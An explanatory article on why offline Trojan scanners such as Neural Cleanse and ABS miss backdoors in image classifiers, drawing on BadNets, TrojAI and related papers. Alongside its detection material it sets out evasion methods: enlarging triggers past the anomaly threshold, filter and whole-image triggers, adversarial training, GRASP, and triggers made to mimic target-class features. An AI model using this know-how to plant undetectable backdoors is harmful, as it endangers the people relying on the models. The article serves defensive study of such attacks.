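# Why offline Trojan scanners miss backdoors: trigger size, trigger location, number of labels, and triggers that change with the input

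## What an offline Trojan scan starts from and has to decide

A Trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that an attacker has put into a machine-learning model. The model handles ordinary inputs normally, but when an input contains a particular change, called the trigger, the model gives an output that the attacker chose in advance. An offline Trojan scanner examines a finished model before anyone uses it and reports whether it contains a Trojan. Scanners exist for many kinds of model, but most of the evidence about how well they work comes from image classifiers, where the basic ideas are also easiest to see.

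### How poisoned data plants a Trojan

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in an image as a list of pixel values and returns a probability for each possible label. The label with the highest probability is its answer. During training, an algorithm runs through a collection of labelled images and adjusts the weights, a little at a time, to shrink the gap between the classifier's outputs and the labels. The algorithm doesn't check whether the labels are right. If every training image with a small yellow square on it is labelled "speed limit", then associating yellow squares with that label shrinks the gap, so training moves the weights toward that association.

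Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) turned this into an attack in *BadNets*. They took 8,612 images of US traffic signs, divided into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some of the stop-sign images, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the sign in each copy, and labelled the copies "speed limit". A network trained on the original images and the copies classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

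On clean images, the same network averaged 89.3% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained network. A customer would have trouble interpreting that gap without an honestly trained network for comparison. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel in a corner. The error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of the honestly trained network, and was sometimes lower. Ordinary accuracy testing misses these backdoors because the test images contain no triggers.

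### The position of someone who receives a model

*A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) describes three ways an outside party can introduce a Trojan: by supplying the training data, by running the training as a service, or by supplying a trained model. In the last two cases, the recipient gets a file of weights and has to take its history largely on trust. Gu and colleagues found early evidence of how much people trust such files when they looked through the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of pre-trained models. They found 22 entries with no checksum (a fingerprint that shows whether a file has changed), and another model whose checksum did not match the file on offer. That model had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch.

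The largest organised effort on this problem was TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced it in February 2019, started work in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to cover removing Trojans as well as detecting them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the tests in rounds. Research teams submitted scanners as sealed software packages, and the institute ran them on models the teams had never seen. Over the programme, the testers built 19,264 models, about half of them Trojaned, including image classifiers, object detectors, language models and malware detectors.

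The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains why the programme concentrated on models that had already been trained. Many organisations buy models from vendors or download them from open repositories, with little or no view of the training data. An attacker can take a model from a site such as Hugging Face, train it a little further to add a Trojan, and upload it again under a similar name. It is less clear whether anyone has done this maliciously. Most of the public cases are academic demonstrations, and the programme found no coordinated attack when it tried its own detection methods on models from public repositories. That result is somewhat reassuring, though the search would have missed any Trojans those methods can't detect.

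The recipient has the model, including its weights, and usually a small set of correctly labeled clean inputs, which are needed to check that the model works. The recipient typically has no training data, no example of the trigger, and no hint of the target label, the label that the attacker wants. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues), one of the first detection methods, assumes these conditions and adds access to substantial computing power. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) assumes a defender with no data and little computing power, because someone who had to outsource the training probably lacks both. The TrojAI teams had an advantage over both of these defenders because each round came with practice models that the teams knew to be clean or Trojaned. Early rounds supplied a thousand or more, while some later ones supplied only one of each.

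From this starting point, the scanner has to decide whether the model contains a Trojan. Knowing the target label and what the trigger looks like would also be useful, but the decision to deploy the model depends on that yes-or-no answer.

It is a little unclear what a scanner's "yes" should mean, because honestly trained networks can be fooled too. An adversarial example is an input with a small change computed to cause an error, and it requires no tampering with the model. *Neural Cleanse* distinguishes the two by noting that an adversarial change typically works on only one image, while a trigger works on many. In practice the distinction is less clear. Reese and colleagues found that clean models often learn shortcuts from their data, such as an association between cows and grass, and that an attacker could exploit some of these "natural Trojans" much like planted ones. They regularly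 caused false alarms throughout the programme. A scanner can therefore correctly find a change that flips a model's answers even when nobody planted it.

### The trigger as a formula

Most work on image Trojans describes the trigger with one equation:

x' = (1 − m)x + m·d

Here x is the clean image, d is the trigger pattern, and x' is the image that goes into the model. The mask m gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the original pixel value the pattern replaces.

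Suppose a pixel on the red face of a stop sign has red, green and blue values of 180, 30 and 40, and the pattern is yellow, with values of 255, 220 and 0. The pixel stays the same if m is 0 and becomes plain yellow if m is 1. If m is 0.2, the red value becomes 0.8 × 180 + 0.2 × 255 = 195, and the same calculation gives 68 for green and 32 for blue. The pixel is then a slightly more orange red, and a person might well overlook the change.

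The usual measure of a trigger's size is the L1 norm of its mask, which is the sum of the mask's values. A trigger with a larger L1 norm is not necessarily easier to see. On a 32 by 32 pixel image, an opaque 4 by 4 patch has a size of 16. A faint overlay with m = 0.1 at every pixel has a size of 102.4, more than six times as large, although the patch is more conspicuous.

Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021), in *MISA*, sort triggers into three types:

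- A patch trigger follows the equation with a mask that is zero almost everywhere. The yellow square is one.
- A whole-image trigger adds a fixed amount to each pixel, x' = x + d, so that a faint pattern covers the entire picture.
- A transformation trigger passes the image through some operation, such as an Instagram-style colour filter.

The filter fits the equation worst. As Fields and colleagues point out, its effect on a pixel depends on the underlying image, so one fixed mask and pattern generally cannot reproduce it across a set of pictures. A scanner that searches for a mask and a pattern is therefore searching for the wrong kind of trigger.

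### How triggers vary, and where they send an input

A static trigger is the same pattern in the same place on every input. A dynamic trigger varies in pattern, location or both from one use to the next. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues, 2020) presents attacks of this kind, designed to get past the defences of the time. An input-specific trigger is a dynamic trigger that the attacker computes from the input that will carry it. In the strict form, which comes from *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020), a trigger made for one image does not work on another.

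In the strict form, each trigger works on only one image, as an adversarial example does. The only remaining difference is that someone trained the model to respond to the trigger.

Trojans also differ in how they change labels. A single-target Trojan sends every input with the trigger to one label. A source-specific Trojan acts only on inputs from certain classes. To build such models, the TrojAI testers also put the trigger on images from the other classes but kept their correct labels, which forced the network to respond to the combination of trigger and class. An all-to-all Trojan gives each class its own target. In the digit experiment by Gu and colleagues, the trigger made the network classify each digit as the next one up, such as a 3 as a 4, on more than 99% of the test images.

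Papers use the names for Trojan types loosely, so it helps to check what a given experiment did. Gu and colleagues call their stop-sign attack "single target", but they relabeled only stop signs, so the attack is closer to a source-specific Trojan.

These distinctions matter because scanners compare labels with one another. A label is infected if the model contains a working trigger for it. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang and colleagues assume that most labels are not infected, reasoning that an attacker who wants to stay hidden will not put many backdoors in one model. Their method therefore looks for the label that stands out from the rest. An all-to-all Trojan infects every label with one trigger, so there is no clean majority for an infected label to stand out from.

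### Scanning before use and checking during use

Kiourti and colleagues divide defences by what they do. Some reconstruct the trigger to decide whether a model is Trojaned, and some decide from statistics of the model or its training data. Others try to erase any backdoor without first checking whether there is one. These three kinds are offline, because the defender applies them before deployment. Online defences examine each input at run time. A last group tries to keep the backdoor out during training, so it can't help someone who receives a finished model.

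Erasure does not show whether a model has a backdoor either, and it can make a clean model less accurate.

The main difference between an offline scan and a run-time check is that the run-time check may have the trigger available, in the input that has just arrived. An offline scan has no such input, so many scanners use trigger inversion, an optimisation search for an input change that acts as a trigger. The search requires some assumption about what kind of change to look for. Consistent with this, Kiourti and colleagues find that offline methods tend to need more computation and more assumptions about the form of the attack.

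Despite the apparent advantages of run-time checks, Fields and colleagues object that the client is exposed to the Trojan while the defence waits for a triggered input. They consider this unacceptable in sensitive applications. The exposure matters more for a car approaching a stop sign, where a single error may cause a crash, than for a photo-sorting service that can tolerate a few misread pictures.

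### Two measures of success

A Trojan's attack success rate is the share of trigger-carrying inputs that get the target label. For the yellow square, it is 90.3%. The attacker can measure this rate, as can a tester who built the model for an experiment, but a defender without the trigger cannot. Most experiments use Trojans with rates well above 90%. Reese and colleagues note that a real attacker might accept a lower rate if the model will receive the trigger many times or has many users.

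The other measure, ROC-AUC, evaluates the scanner. Most scanners give each model a score for how suspicious it looks, and ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen Trojaned model scores above a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose two Trojaned models score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The Trojaned model scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect scanner gives 1.

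TrojAI first ranked teams by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes very heavily, so teams spent much of their effort adjusting their probabilities, for instance by keeping them from getting too close to 0 or 1. The programme then made ROC-AUC its main measure because it depends only on the order of the scores.

That suits a contest, but the buyer of a single model has no ranking to consult and needs a threshold above which a model counts as Trojaned. A good ROC-AUC does not supply one. Fields and colleagues show how much the choice of threshold matters. Their scanner scores a model by how far the final-layer weights for one label differ from those for the other labels. On TrojAI image classifiers with patch triggers, with a threshold of 0.297, it missed 1% of the Trojaned models and raised a false alarm on 8.6% of the clean ones. Raising the threshold to 0.492 reduced false alarms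 to 1% but increased misses to 8%.

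## The standard scan, step by step

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, checks a model for a Trojan by comparing its labels. For each label, it searches for the smallest trigger that makes the model classify images as that label. If one label needs a far smaller trigger than the others, the scan reports a Trojan. Most later work on trigger inversion starts from this method, and researchers still use it as a baseline in 2026.

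### Why size can give a trigger away

Take a large set of clean images and make the same change to all of them. Let δ(t) be the size of the smallest change, measured by the L1 norm of its mask, that makes the model give label t to every image. If an attacker has planted a trigger T with target label t, then adding T is one such change, so the smallest one can't be larger than T:

δ(t) ≤ |T|

This holds by definition, as long as the trigger works on every image. The method also needs a claim about the labels that the attacker left alone:

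|T| ≪ δ(i), for every uninfected label i

The symbol ≪ means "much smaller than". The argument is that a change that sends every image to an uninfected label must alter many pixels, because it has to overcome the ordinary features of stop signs, warning signs and everything else at once. A Trojaned network has learned a shortcut to the target label that works whatever else is in the image. An attacker who wants the trigger to go unnoticed will also keep it small.

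This claim is plausible but not guaranteed, because the attacker chooses the trigger's size and a clean model may have learned a shortcut to an uninfected label. If the claim holds, δ(t) is far below δ for every other label, so the scan only has to estimate δ for each label and look for an unusually low value.

### Inverting a trigger for one label

To estimate δ for a candidate label t, the scan uses the trigger equation x' = (1 − m)x + m·d and treats the mask m and the pattern d as unknowns. Over a set of clean images x, it minimises

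ℓ(t, f(x')) + λ·|m|

Here f(x') is the model's output for the changed image, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to label t. The loss falls from 4.6 to 0.01 as that probability rises from 0.01 to 0.99. |m| is the L1 norm of the mask, and λ sets how heavily a large trigger is penalized. With λ at 0.01, a mask of size 100 adds 1 to the total, while a mask of size 16 adds 0.16.

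The procedure is like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the algorithm adjusts the mask and pattern in small steps that lower the total. To allow small steps, the mask can take any value between 0 and 1, even though the patches in early attacks either replaced a pixel or left it alone.

Raising λ shrinks the trigger, but if λ is too high, the trigger fails on many images. The scan therefore adjusts λ as it runs, shrinking the mask while the trigger still flips more than 99% of the clean images to the candidate label. Wang and colleagues found that detection did not depend much on the exact percentage. They mostly ran the search on training images, which a recipient rarely has, but test images worked about as well.

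Because of the 99% rule, the search produces a working trigger for every label, infected or not. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), which studies models that match images with text, reports success rates of 99.3% to 99.6% for triggers that Neural Cleanse produced, both in a clean model and in models with four kinds of Trojan. Since the success rate of an inverted trigger doesn't distinguish an infected label from a clean one, the verdict depends entirely on the size of the mask.

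### Comparing the labels

The scan repeats this search for every label, so its running time grows with the number of labels. The scan then has one trigger size per label and needs a rule for deciding whether the smallest is suspiciously small.

Suppose a model has ten labels, and the searches return masks of sizes 30, 90, 95, 98, 100, 102, 104, 106, 110 and 112. The median is 101. The distances from the median are 71, 11, 6, 3, 1, 1, 3, 5, 9 and 11, and the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 5.5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 8.15, which is on the same scale as a standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). A label's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by this scaled deviation. The index is 71 / 8.15 = 8.7 for the label at 30 and 1.3 for the label at 90.

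Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median. It ignores unusually large triggers because they only mean that the label is hard to reach. The threshold is 2 because about 95% of values in a normal distribution lie within two standard deviations of the mean.

The more familiar mean and standard deviation would work less well, because the outlier distorts both. In the example, the label at 30 pulls the mean down to 94.7 and pushes the standard deviation up to 22.5, so that label lies only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean. If the label at 90 were also infected, with a trigger of size 30, both infected labels would lie just under 2 standard deviations below the mean and a scan using these measures would miss them, although their median-based index would still be 8.7.

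### The original test

Wang and colleagues tested the scan on six Trojaned models and their clean counterparts. They trained four of the Trojaned models using Gu and colleagues' poisoning method. One recognised handwritten digits, one recognised German traffic signs, and two recognised faces. In all four, the trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered 1% to 2% of the image and worked at least 97% of the time.

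The other two were face-recognition models from the inventors of a different method, Trojan Attack. That attack designs a trigger that strongly activates chosen neurons, then retrains the model to connect those neurons to the target label. It doesn't need the original training data. The triggers in these models, a square and a watermark, covered 7% of the image.

In all six Trojaned models, the label with the smallest trigger had an anomaly index above 3. In the clean models, the index was always below 2. The scan therefore classified every model correctly, but it sometimes flagged uninfected labels as well. In the YouTube Face model, which has 1,283 labels, it flagged 23 uninfected labels along with the infected one. In the Trojan Attack model with the square, it flagged one uninfected label.

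Wang and colleagues consider these extra labels harmless because they really are easier to reach than the rest, and retraining the model to ignore their triggers lowered accuracy by less than 1%. That is reasonable if the user only wants to know whether the model has a backdoor, or to remove it. Someone trying to work out which label the attacker was targeting would have had 24 candidates.

The YouTube Face result also shows that the threshold is only a rough guide. If trigger sizes followed a normal distribution, about 29 of 1,283 labels would fall below the threshold by chance, even in a clean model. The clean YouTube Face model had none, so its trigger sizes evidently don't follow that distribution closely. The test was also too small to estimate a false-alarm rate, because it included only five different clean models (the two Trojan Attack models came from the same clean original).

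### How close the inverted trigger comes to the real one

The search looks for the smallest trigger that works, which may not be the one the attacker used. The sizes below are the mask L1 norms that Wang and colleagues report.

| Model | Labels | Planted trigger | Inverted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
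| PubFig (faces) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the first four models, the inverted trigger appeared in the right corner and looked roughly like the white square, with some pixels missing or the wrong colour. These differences probably arise because a network doesn't learn the exact shape and colour of its trigger, and because the penalty on size removes any pixels the Trojan doesn't need.

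In the Trojan Attack models, the inverted triggers differed from the planted ones in location and appearance, and were 6 to 11 times smaller. That attack works by exciting certain neurons, so many patterns can activate the backdoor, and the search finds one of the smallest.

An inverted trigger can be good evidence that a model has a Trojan but still describe the Trojan poorly, which matters for repairs. When Wang and colleagues switched off the 30% of neurons that responded most to the inverted square, its success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's own trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

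### What the scan takes for granted

Each step of the method works only under certain conditions:

- The trigger is small. Otherwise the infected label's mask is about as large as the others and doesn't stand out.
- The trigger works from a fixed place, because the search uses one mask for all images. A trigger that the attacker moves around can still meet this condition if the model responds to it in every position.
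- The trigger is the same for every input, because the search also uses one pattern for all images.
- The trigger replaces pixels or blends with them, which leaves out colour filters.
- The trigger works on images from nearly every class. With a source-specific Trojan, the planted trigger would not flip 99% of the images, so the search would have to find something larger.
- Few labels are infected. The median has to describe uninfected labels.
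- The search can reach the trigger by small steps from its starting point.

The trigger's pattern does not have to be simple for the scan to work. When Wang and colleagues replaced the white square with a square of randomly coloured pixels, the scan still flagged all four models.

They also suggest handling source-specific Trojans by running a separate search for each pair of source and target labels, using only images from the source label. This multiplies the number of searches by the number of labels, so YouTube Face would need 1.6 million. The method succeeded on one digit-recognition model, which is thin evidence that it would work at that scale. They propose a divide-and-conquer search to reduce the computation but leave its evaluation to future work.

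The last condition on the list is easy to overlook. Reese and colleagues describe work from the TrojAI programme in which researchers found that the output of a Trojaned model often changes slowly around inputs that carry the trigger. A nearly correct trigger then has some effect, which gives the search a slope to follow. The same researchers built GRASP, an attack that alters this slope during training. It evaded gradient-based inversion methods, and the Trojan still worked. A trigger can therefore escape the search even if it is small, static and effective on every image.

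Reese and colleagues describe similar limits of trigger inversion. It assumes that the trigger is "consistent and small", needs a lot of computing power and careful tuning, and can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same label or when the trigger resembles ordinary data. Having several triggers seems to be less of a problem for detecting a backdoor than for removing it. Wang and colleagues trained a traffic-sign model with nine triggers, which were white squares in different positions, all with the same target label. One run found only one of the triggers, which is enough to flag the model, but it took three rounds of scanning and repair to get the success rate of all nine below 5%.

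Inversion nevertheless did well in much of the programme. In the four image-classification rounds from June 2020 to February 2021, the inversion scanners from a team led by Purdue University had ROC-AUCs of 0.90 to 0.92. A team from Indiana University also used inversion but scored only 0.61 to 0.71 in three of the same rounds, so performance evidently depends a lot on the details of the search.

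A recent comparison shows what happens to Neural Cleanse itself when attackers don't respect its assumptions. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, tested it on 1,200 Trojaned and 210 clean models. On handwritten digits, where every trigger was a patch, it detected all 20 Trojaned models and raised no false alarms. The other datasets mixed patches with faint overlays, image distortions and input-specific triggers:

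| Dataset | Trojaned models detected | False alarms on clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 53% | 18% |
| German traffic signs | 54% | 13% |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 70% | 16% |

Yu and colleagues give an overall detection rate of 45%, but this must be an error, since it is lower than the rate on any of the four datasets. Weighting the four rates by the number of models in each dataset gives about 58%. They were comparing the older method with their own scanner, but they did not put the older method at a disadvantage. They found that its fixed threshold became unsuitable when the architecture or dataset changed, so they chose the best threshold for each combination, which a recipient with one unfamiliar model couldn't do.

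### Starting from single neurons

Neural Cleanse uses the inside of the network only to calculate which way to adjust the mask and pattern. It has no information about where a Trojan might be, so its search can settle on something other than the trigger. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to label any image with a yellow rectangle as an airplane. Run on the airplane label, Neural Cleanse had a 60% chance of producing something close to the rectangle and a 40% chance of producing a shape that probably represents a wing, depending on the random starting point. A wing also pushes the network toward the airplane label, but it takes more pixels than the rectangle, so the label might not stand out from the others.

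Their own scanner, ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), looks for suspicious neurons before it inverts triggers. A neuron is a small unit in one of a network's layers. For each input it produces a number, its activation, which feeds into the next layer. Liu and colleagues reason that poisoned training teaches the network to treat the trigger as a very strong feature of the target label, and that one or a few neurons come to represent that feature.

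#### Finding the neurons

ABS runs a clean image through the model and records all the activations. It then picks one neuron, holds the others in its layer at their recorded values, and tries a range of activations for the chosen neuron, computing the output for every label each time. In the paper's example, a neuron has an activation of 20 on a clean image, and the output for the label "car" is 0.1. Raising the activation to about 70 increases the output for "car" to 1.2, which is higher than the output for any other label.

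A normal label occupies a limited region of the space of possible activations. Because the trigger has to work on any image, the region that leads to the target label cuts across the whole space, and the scan should reach it from any starting image. This is why ABS can work with one clean image per label.

Many ordinary neurons also push labels up, so ABS ranks the neurons. For each neuron and label, it takes the smallest rise across all the images, which rules out neurons that affect only some images. A neuron's score is the largest of these rises minus the second-largest. Suppose one neuron raises "deer" by at least 7 on every image and "horse" by at least 6. It probably represents something the two animals share, and its score is 1. Another neuron raises "airplane" by at least 5 and no other label by more than 0.5. Its score is 4.5, so it ranks higher even though its effect is smaller.

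#### Inverting and testing the trigger

A neuron can have a strong effect at an activation that no real image produces. ABS therefore takes the ten highest-ranked neurons and searches for an image change that strongly activates each one. The search favours high activation in that neuron, little change in the rest of its layer and a small mask. It heavily penalises masks above a size cap, which Liu and colleagues set at 6% of the image in most experiments. For filter triggers, the search replaces the mask and pattern with a simple transformation that computes each new pixel from the old one and the largest, smallest and average values around it.

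ABS uses 30% of the available images for this search and tests the resulting trigger on the rest. The main evidence of a backdoor is the trigger's success rate, which is the share of test images it flips. ABS limits the trigger's size and compares success rates, whereas Neural Cleanse fixes the success rate and compares sizes. To decide, ABS checks whether the success rate is an outlier among those for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

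#### Results

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 Trojaned and 144 clean models, with patches, faint overlays and two Instagram filters as triggers. For most kinds of Trojaned model, the triggers that ABS reconstructed changed the model's label for every test image. The lowest rate was 77%, for a traffic-sign detector whose trigger is a picture of a bomb. The rate for the clean version of that detector was 5%.

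In reported tests on seven combinations of dataset and architecture, with pixel triggers covering about 6% of the image, ABS scored 98% to 100%. Neural Cleanse scored 60% to 78% with the full training set and 7% to 33% with one image per label. With so few images, Neural Cleanse can easily find a small change that happens to make the model assign all of them to an uninfected label.

This comparison makes ABS look somewhat better than it should. The figures for Neural Cleanse are the share of Trojaned models in which it flagged the right label, while those for ABS are the average success rate of its inverted triggers. The triggers were also large enough to cause Neural Cleanse trouble. The results still favour ABS, since its success rates on Trojaned models were nearly all well above those on clean ones.

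The gap was narrowest on CIFAR-10, where the inverted trigger for some clean models flipped the prediction on 80% of the test images. Some of these triggers looked like antlers. Most pictures of deer in the dataset have antlers, and the models had learned to rely on them so heavily that adding antlers to other pictures made the models classify them as deer. Natural Trojans like these later caused false alarms in TrojAI.

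The same ambiguity arose when Liu and colleagues scanned 30 models of unknown history from the Caffe Model Zoo. In one model that estimates age, the inverted trigger made the network classify 88% of test images as showing someone aged 25 to 32. The highest rate among the other 14 age models was 57%. Liu and colleagues call the model "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion. One gender classifier reached 86%, but another reached 83%, so the higher rate is weak evidence of a backdoor.

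#### The assumptions that remain

ABS still assumes that each target label has one trigger, that the trigger works on images of any class, and that exciting a single neuron is enough to reveal it. Liu and colleagues tested the single-neuron assumption by training models to spread the Trojan across many neurons, or to keep activations similar with and without the trigger. ABS detected these models, but only by examining the top 40 neurons instead of the top 10.

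Source-specific Trojans were harder to detect. In a model with ten triggers, each of which made the model classify inputs from one class as the next, ABS found nine. But a trigger that needs to work on only one class is also easier to find in a clean model, where triggers for the deer label reached a 100% success rate.

The size cap is also an assumption, but the user can change it. When Liu and colleagues varied both the cap and the trigger, the inverted trigger flipped the model's prediction on at least 85% of test images whenever the cap was at least as large as the planted trigger.

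## When the trigger is larger or smaller than the scanner expects

Neural Cleanse penalises large triggers, and ABS searches only below a size cap. Both rely on the attacker's trigger being smaller than anything that would fool a clean model. An attacker can break that assumption by using a bigger trigger. The assumption also fails when a clean model has learned a shortcut that a small patch can set off, and the scanner then raises a false alarm.

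### How large a trigger has to be to escape

Wang and colleagues planted white-square triggers from 4 by 4 pixels (1.6% of the image) to 16 by 16 (25%) in their traffic-sign model and ran Neural Cleanse with the same settings each time. The inverted trigger grew along with the planted one. The infected label still stood out with triggers up to 14 by 14 pixels. With larger triggers, the inverted trigger for the infected label was about as large as those for the uninfected labels, and the anomaly index fell below the threshold of 2.

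The limit differed between models. Neural Cleanse detected triggers covering up to 18% of the image on handwritten digits and up to 39% on YouTube Face. The limits differ because the scan compares each label's trigger only with those for the other labels, so a fairly large planted trigger still looks small if the clean labels need very large ones. Wang and colleagues expect clean labels to need larger triggers in models with more labels, since one change then has to override more kinds of image. Their three limits fit that explanation only loosely. The YouTube Face model has 128 times as many labels as the digit model but a limit only about twice as high, and the two models also differ in image size and architecture.

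In the ten-label example from the previous section, the infected label had a trigger of size 30 and the other nine ranged from 90 to 112. If the infected label's trigger had size 88 instead, the median would still be 101 and the scaled deviation still 8.15. The anomaly index would then be 13 / 8.15 = 1.6, which is below the threshold of 2, so the model would pass. The infected label would still have the smallest trigger, but that doesn't indicate a backdoor, because one label has the smallest trigger in a clean model too. To be flagged in this example, a label needs a trigger smaller than 101 − 2 × 8.15 = 84.7.

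The spread of sizes among the clean labels matters as much as their typical size. If the other nine sizes were twice as far from 101, the scaled deviation would double to 16.3 and the cut-off would drop to 68.4. A trigger of size 70 would then pass. An attacker who has the model can run Neural Cleanse on it and enlarge the trigger until the index drops below 2.

The drawback of a large trigger is that people notice it more easily. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but add that there may be ways to enlarge a trigger without making it more obvious. One way is to use a faint overlay.

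### Planted size and inverted size

A scanner can still catch a backdoor with a large trigger, because its search may find a much smaller trigger that also works. Neural Cleanse flagged the Trojan Attack face model with the square trigger, even though the planted mask was 11 times as large as the one it recovered.

Activations inside the network help explain the difference. Wang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most to the backdoor. In the face model, these neurons had an average activation of 2.1 on clean images, 8.1 with the inverted trigger and 17.1 with the planted square. In the digit model, where the two triggers were similar in size, the figures were 1.2, 4.2 and 4.7. The planted square in the face model therefore activated the backdoor neurons about twice as strongly as necessary, so the search could find a smaller trigger that still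 worked.

An attacker can prevent the search from finding a smaller pattern that also activates the backdoor. Reese and colleagues note that adversarial training, which here means training the model to ignore patterns that nearly match the trigger, can produce a backdoor that responds only to the exact pattern.

Whole-image triggers are hard to detect for a different reason. The faint overlay described earlier has a size of 102.4, above the median in the ten-label example. If the network has learned to respond to the pattern as a whole, no small piece of it will activate the backdoor. A mask and pattern can't reproduce a colour filter. Neural Cleanse still returns some patch that flips the images, but the patch's size has little to do with the filter.

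*Odyssey* (Edraki, Karim and colleagues, 2020) criticises trigger-inversion methods for assuming that the defender knows the trigger's size, which it calls "not pragmatic in real-world scenarios". This is a fair objection to methods with a fixed size cap, but less fair to Neural Cleanse, which doesn't need to know the trigger's size but does need it to be small compared with the triggers for other labels.

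Their own test of Neural Cleanse is weak evidence about the effect of trigger size. It classified 66.8% of their CIFAR-10 models correctly but caught only 41% of the Trojaned ones. Most of their triggers covered 1% to 3% of the image. They also put triggers in random places and, in many models, sent different classes to different targets, so something other than size probably caused most of the misses.

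### The cost of a higher size cap

Raising the cap on trigger size lets a scanner search for larger triggers, but it can also cause more false alarms on clean models. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), from the group that built ABS, measured this effect in *EX-RAY* using models from the second TrojAI round, which classify synthetic traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. In the 276 models with polygon-shaped triggers, the planted triggers covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so the cap must be at least 3,200 to include them all. At that setting, ABS raised false alarms on more than 400 of the 552 clean models. Lower caps caused far fewer false alarms but excluded the larger triggers.

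The false alarms come from natural triggers, such as the antlers that ABS found in clean CIFAR-10 models. Natural triggers are unavoidable above a certain size. If someone covers 80% of a picture with part of a picture from another class, the model will probably predict the other class, and it would be odd to call that a defect.

Some natural triggers are much smaller. In a clean ImageNet model that Liu and colleagues downloaded, a patch of 25 by 25 pixels containing what looked like a junco's eye and beak made the network classify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos, another kind of bird. In one clean TrojAI model, two of the signs were blue octagons that differed only in the small symbol at the centre. ABS found a trigger resembling one of these symbols, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported the model as Trojaned. The trigger was no larger than many planted ones, so a size threshold could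 not have distinguished it from them.

Planted triggers can also be as large as ordinary objects. In a composite attack on a face-recognition model, the trigger is two particular people appearing in one picture, and different photographs of them work. To find it, a scanner would need a trigger-size limit about as large as a face, and clean models have many natural triggers of that size.

### Telling natural triggers from planted ones

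Ex-Ray, a method by Liu and colleagues, examines a trigger that another scanner has found. It treats the trigger as natural if it consists of features that normally distinguish the two classes, such as the junco's beak. By contrast, a yellow square that turns stop signs into speed-limit signs has little to do with the usual differences between those signs.

Ex-Ray makes the comparison using activations in a late layer of the network. It searches for the smallest set of neurons whose activations can switch the model's output between the original class, V, and the target class, T. Copying these activations from T images into V images must make the model output T, and copying them from V images into T images must make it output V. If the classes were two people who differed only in their noses, the set would contain the neurons that represent noses. Ex-Ray then repeats the search with V images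 and the same V images carrying the trigger, which finds the neurons that the trigger relies on. If the two sets overlap heavily, the trigger is probably natural.

Liu and colleagues show that a simpler check, measuring how close the activations of images with the trigger are to those of real T images, fails to tell planted triggers from natural ones. The distance was 0.59 in one Trojaned model and 0.74 in the clean model with the octagons, so the planted trigger came closer to the target class than the natural one did. The check fails because raw distance counts every neuron, including the many that don't affect the choice between V and T.

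Across TrojAI rounds 2 to 4, adding Ex-Ray to ABS removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms and improved accuracy by 17% to 41%. It also increased missed Trojans by up to 30%, because some planted triggers overlap with the normal differences between classes. An attacker who knew about Ex-Ray could try to evade it by choosing a trigger that looks like part of the target class.

Liu and colleagues argue that nobody should blame a model for its natural triggers, and that users can live with them if they know about them. That makes sense for deciding whether someone tampered with the model. But it is less reassuring if the worry is that someone will fool the model in use, because a patch that makes it label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos works whether or not anyone planted the trigger.

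### How often natural triggers mislead scanners

Reese and colleagues took each team's best scanner from the first twelve TrojAI rounds, which covered text as well as images, and counted the clean models that at least half the teams misjudged. The share ranged from 1% in round 11 to 14% in rounds 1 and 5. In round 2 it was only 3%, or 2 of 72 models, although Liu and colleagues had found that up to 40% of that round's 552 clean practice models contained natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. The best scanners could apparently discount most of these natural triggers.

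The commonly misjudged clean models tended to have undergone stronger adversarial training than other clean models, though not in every round. In some rounds, many of them shared a training dataset. Reese and colleagues call these models only candidates for natural vulnerabilities, because a scanner can misjudge a clean model for other reasons.

They therefore tested the round 11 models directly by computing the most effective patch for each one. They tried three sizes on the traffic sign and three in the background. Large patches fooled both clean and Trojaned models. A 48 by 48 pixel background patch on a 256 by 256 image often worked as though it were the main sign. Plain black patches and random noise had no effect in the background at any size, so a patch's content mattered as well as its area.

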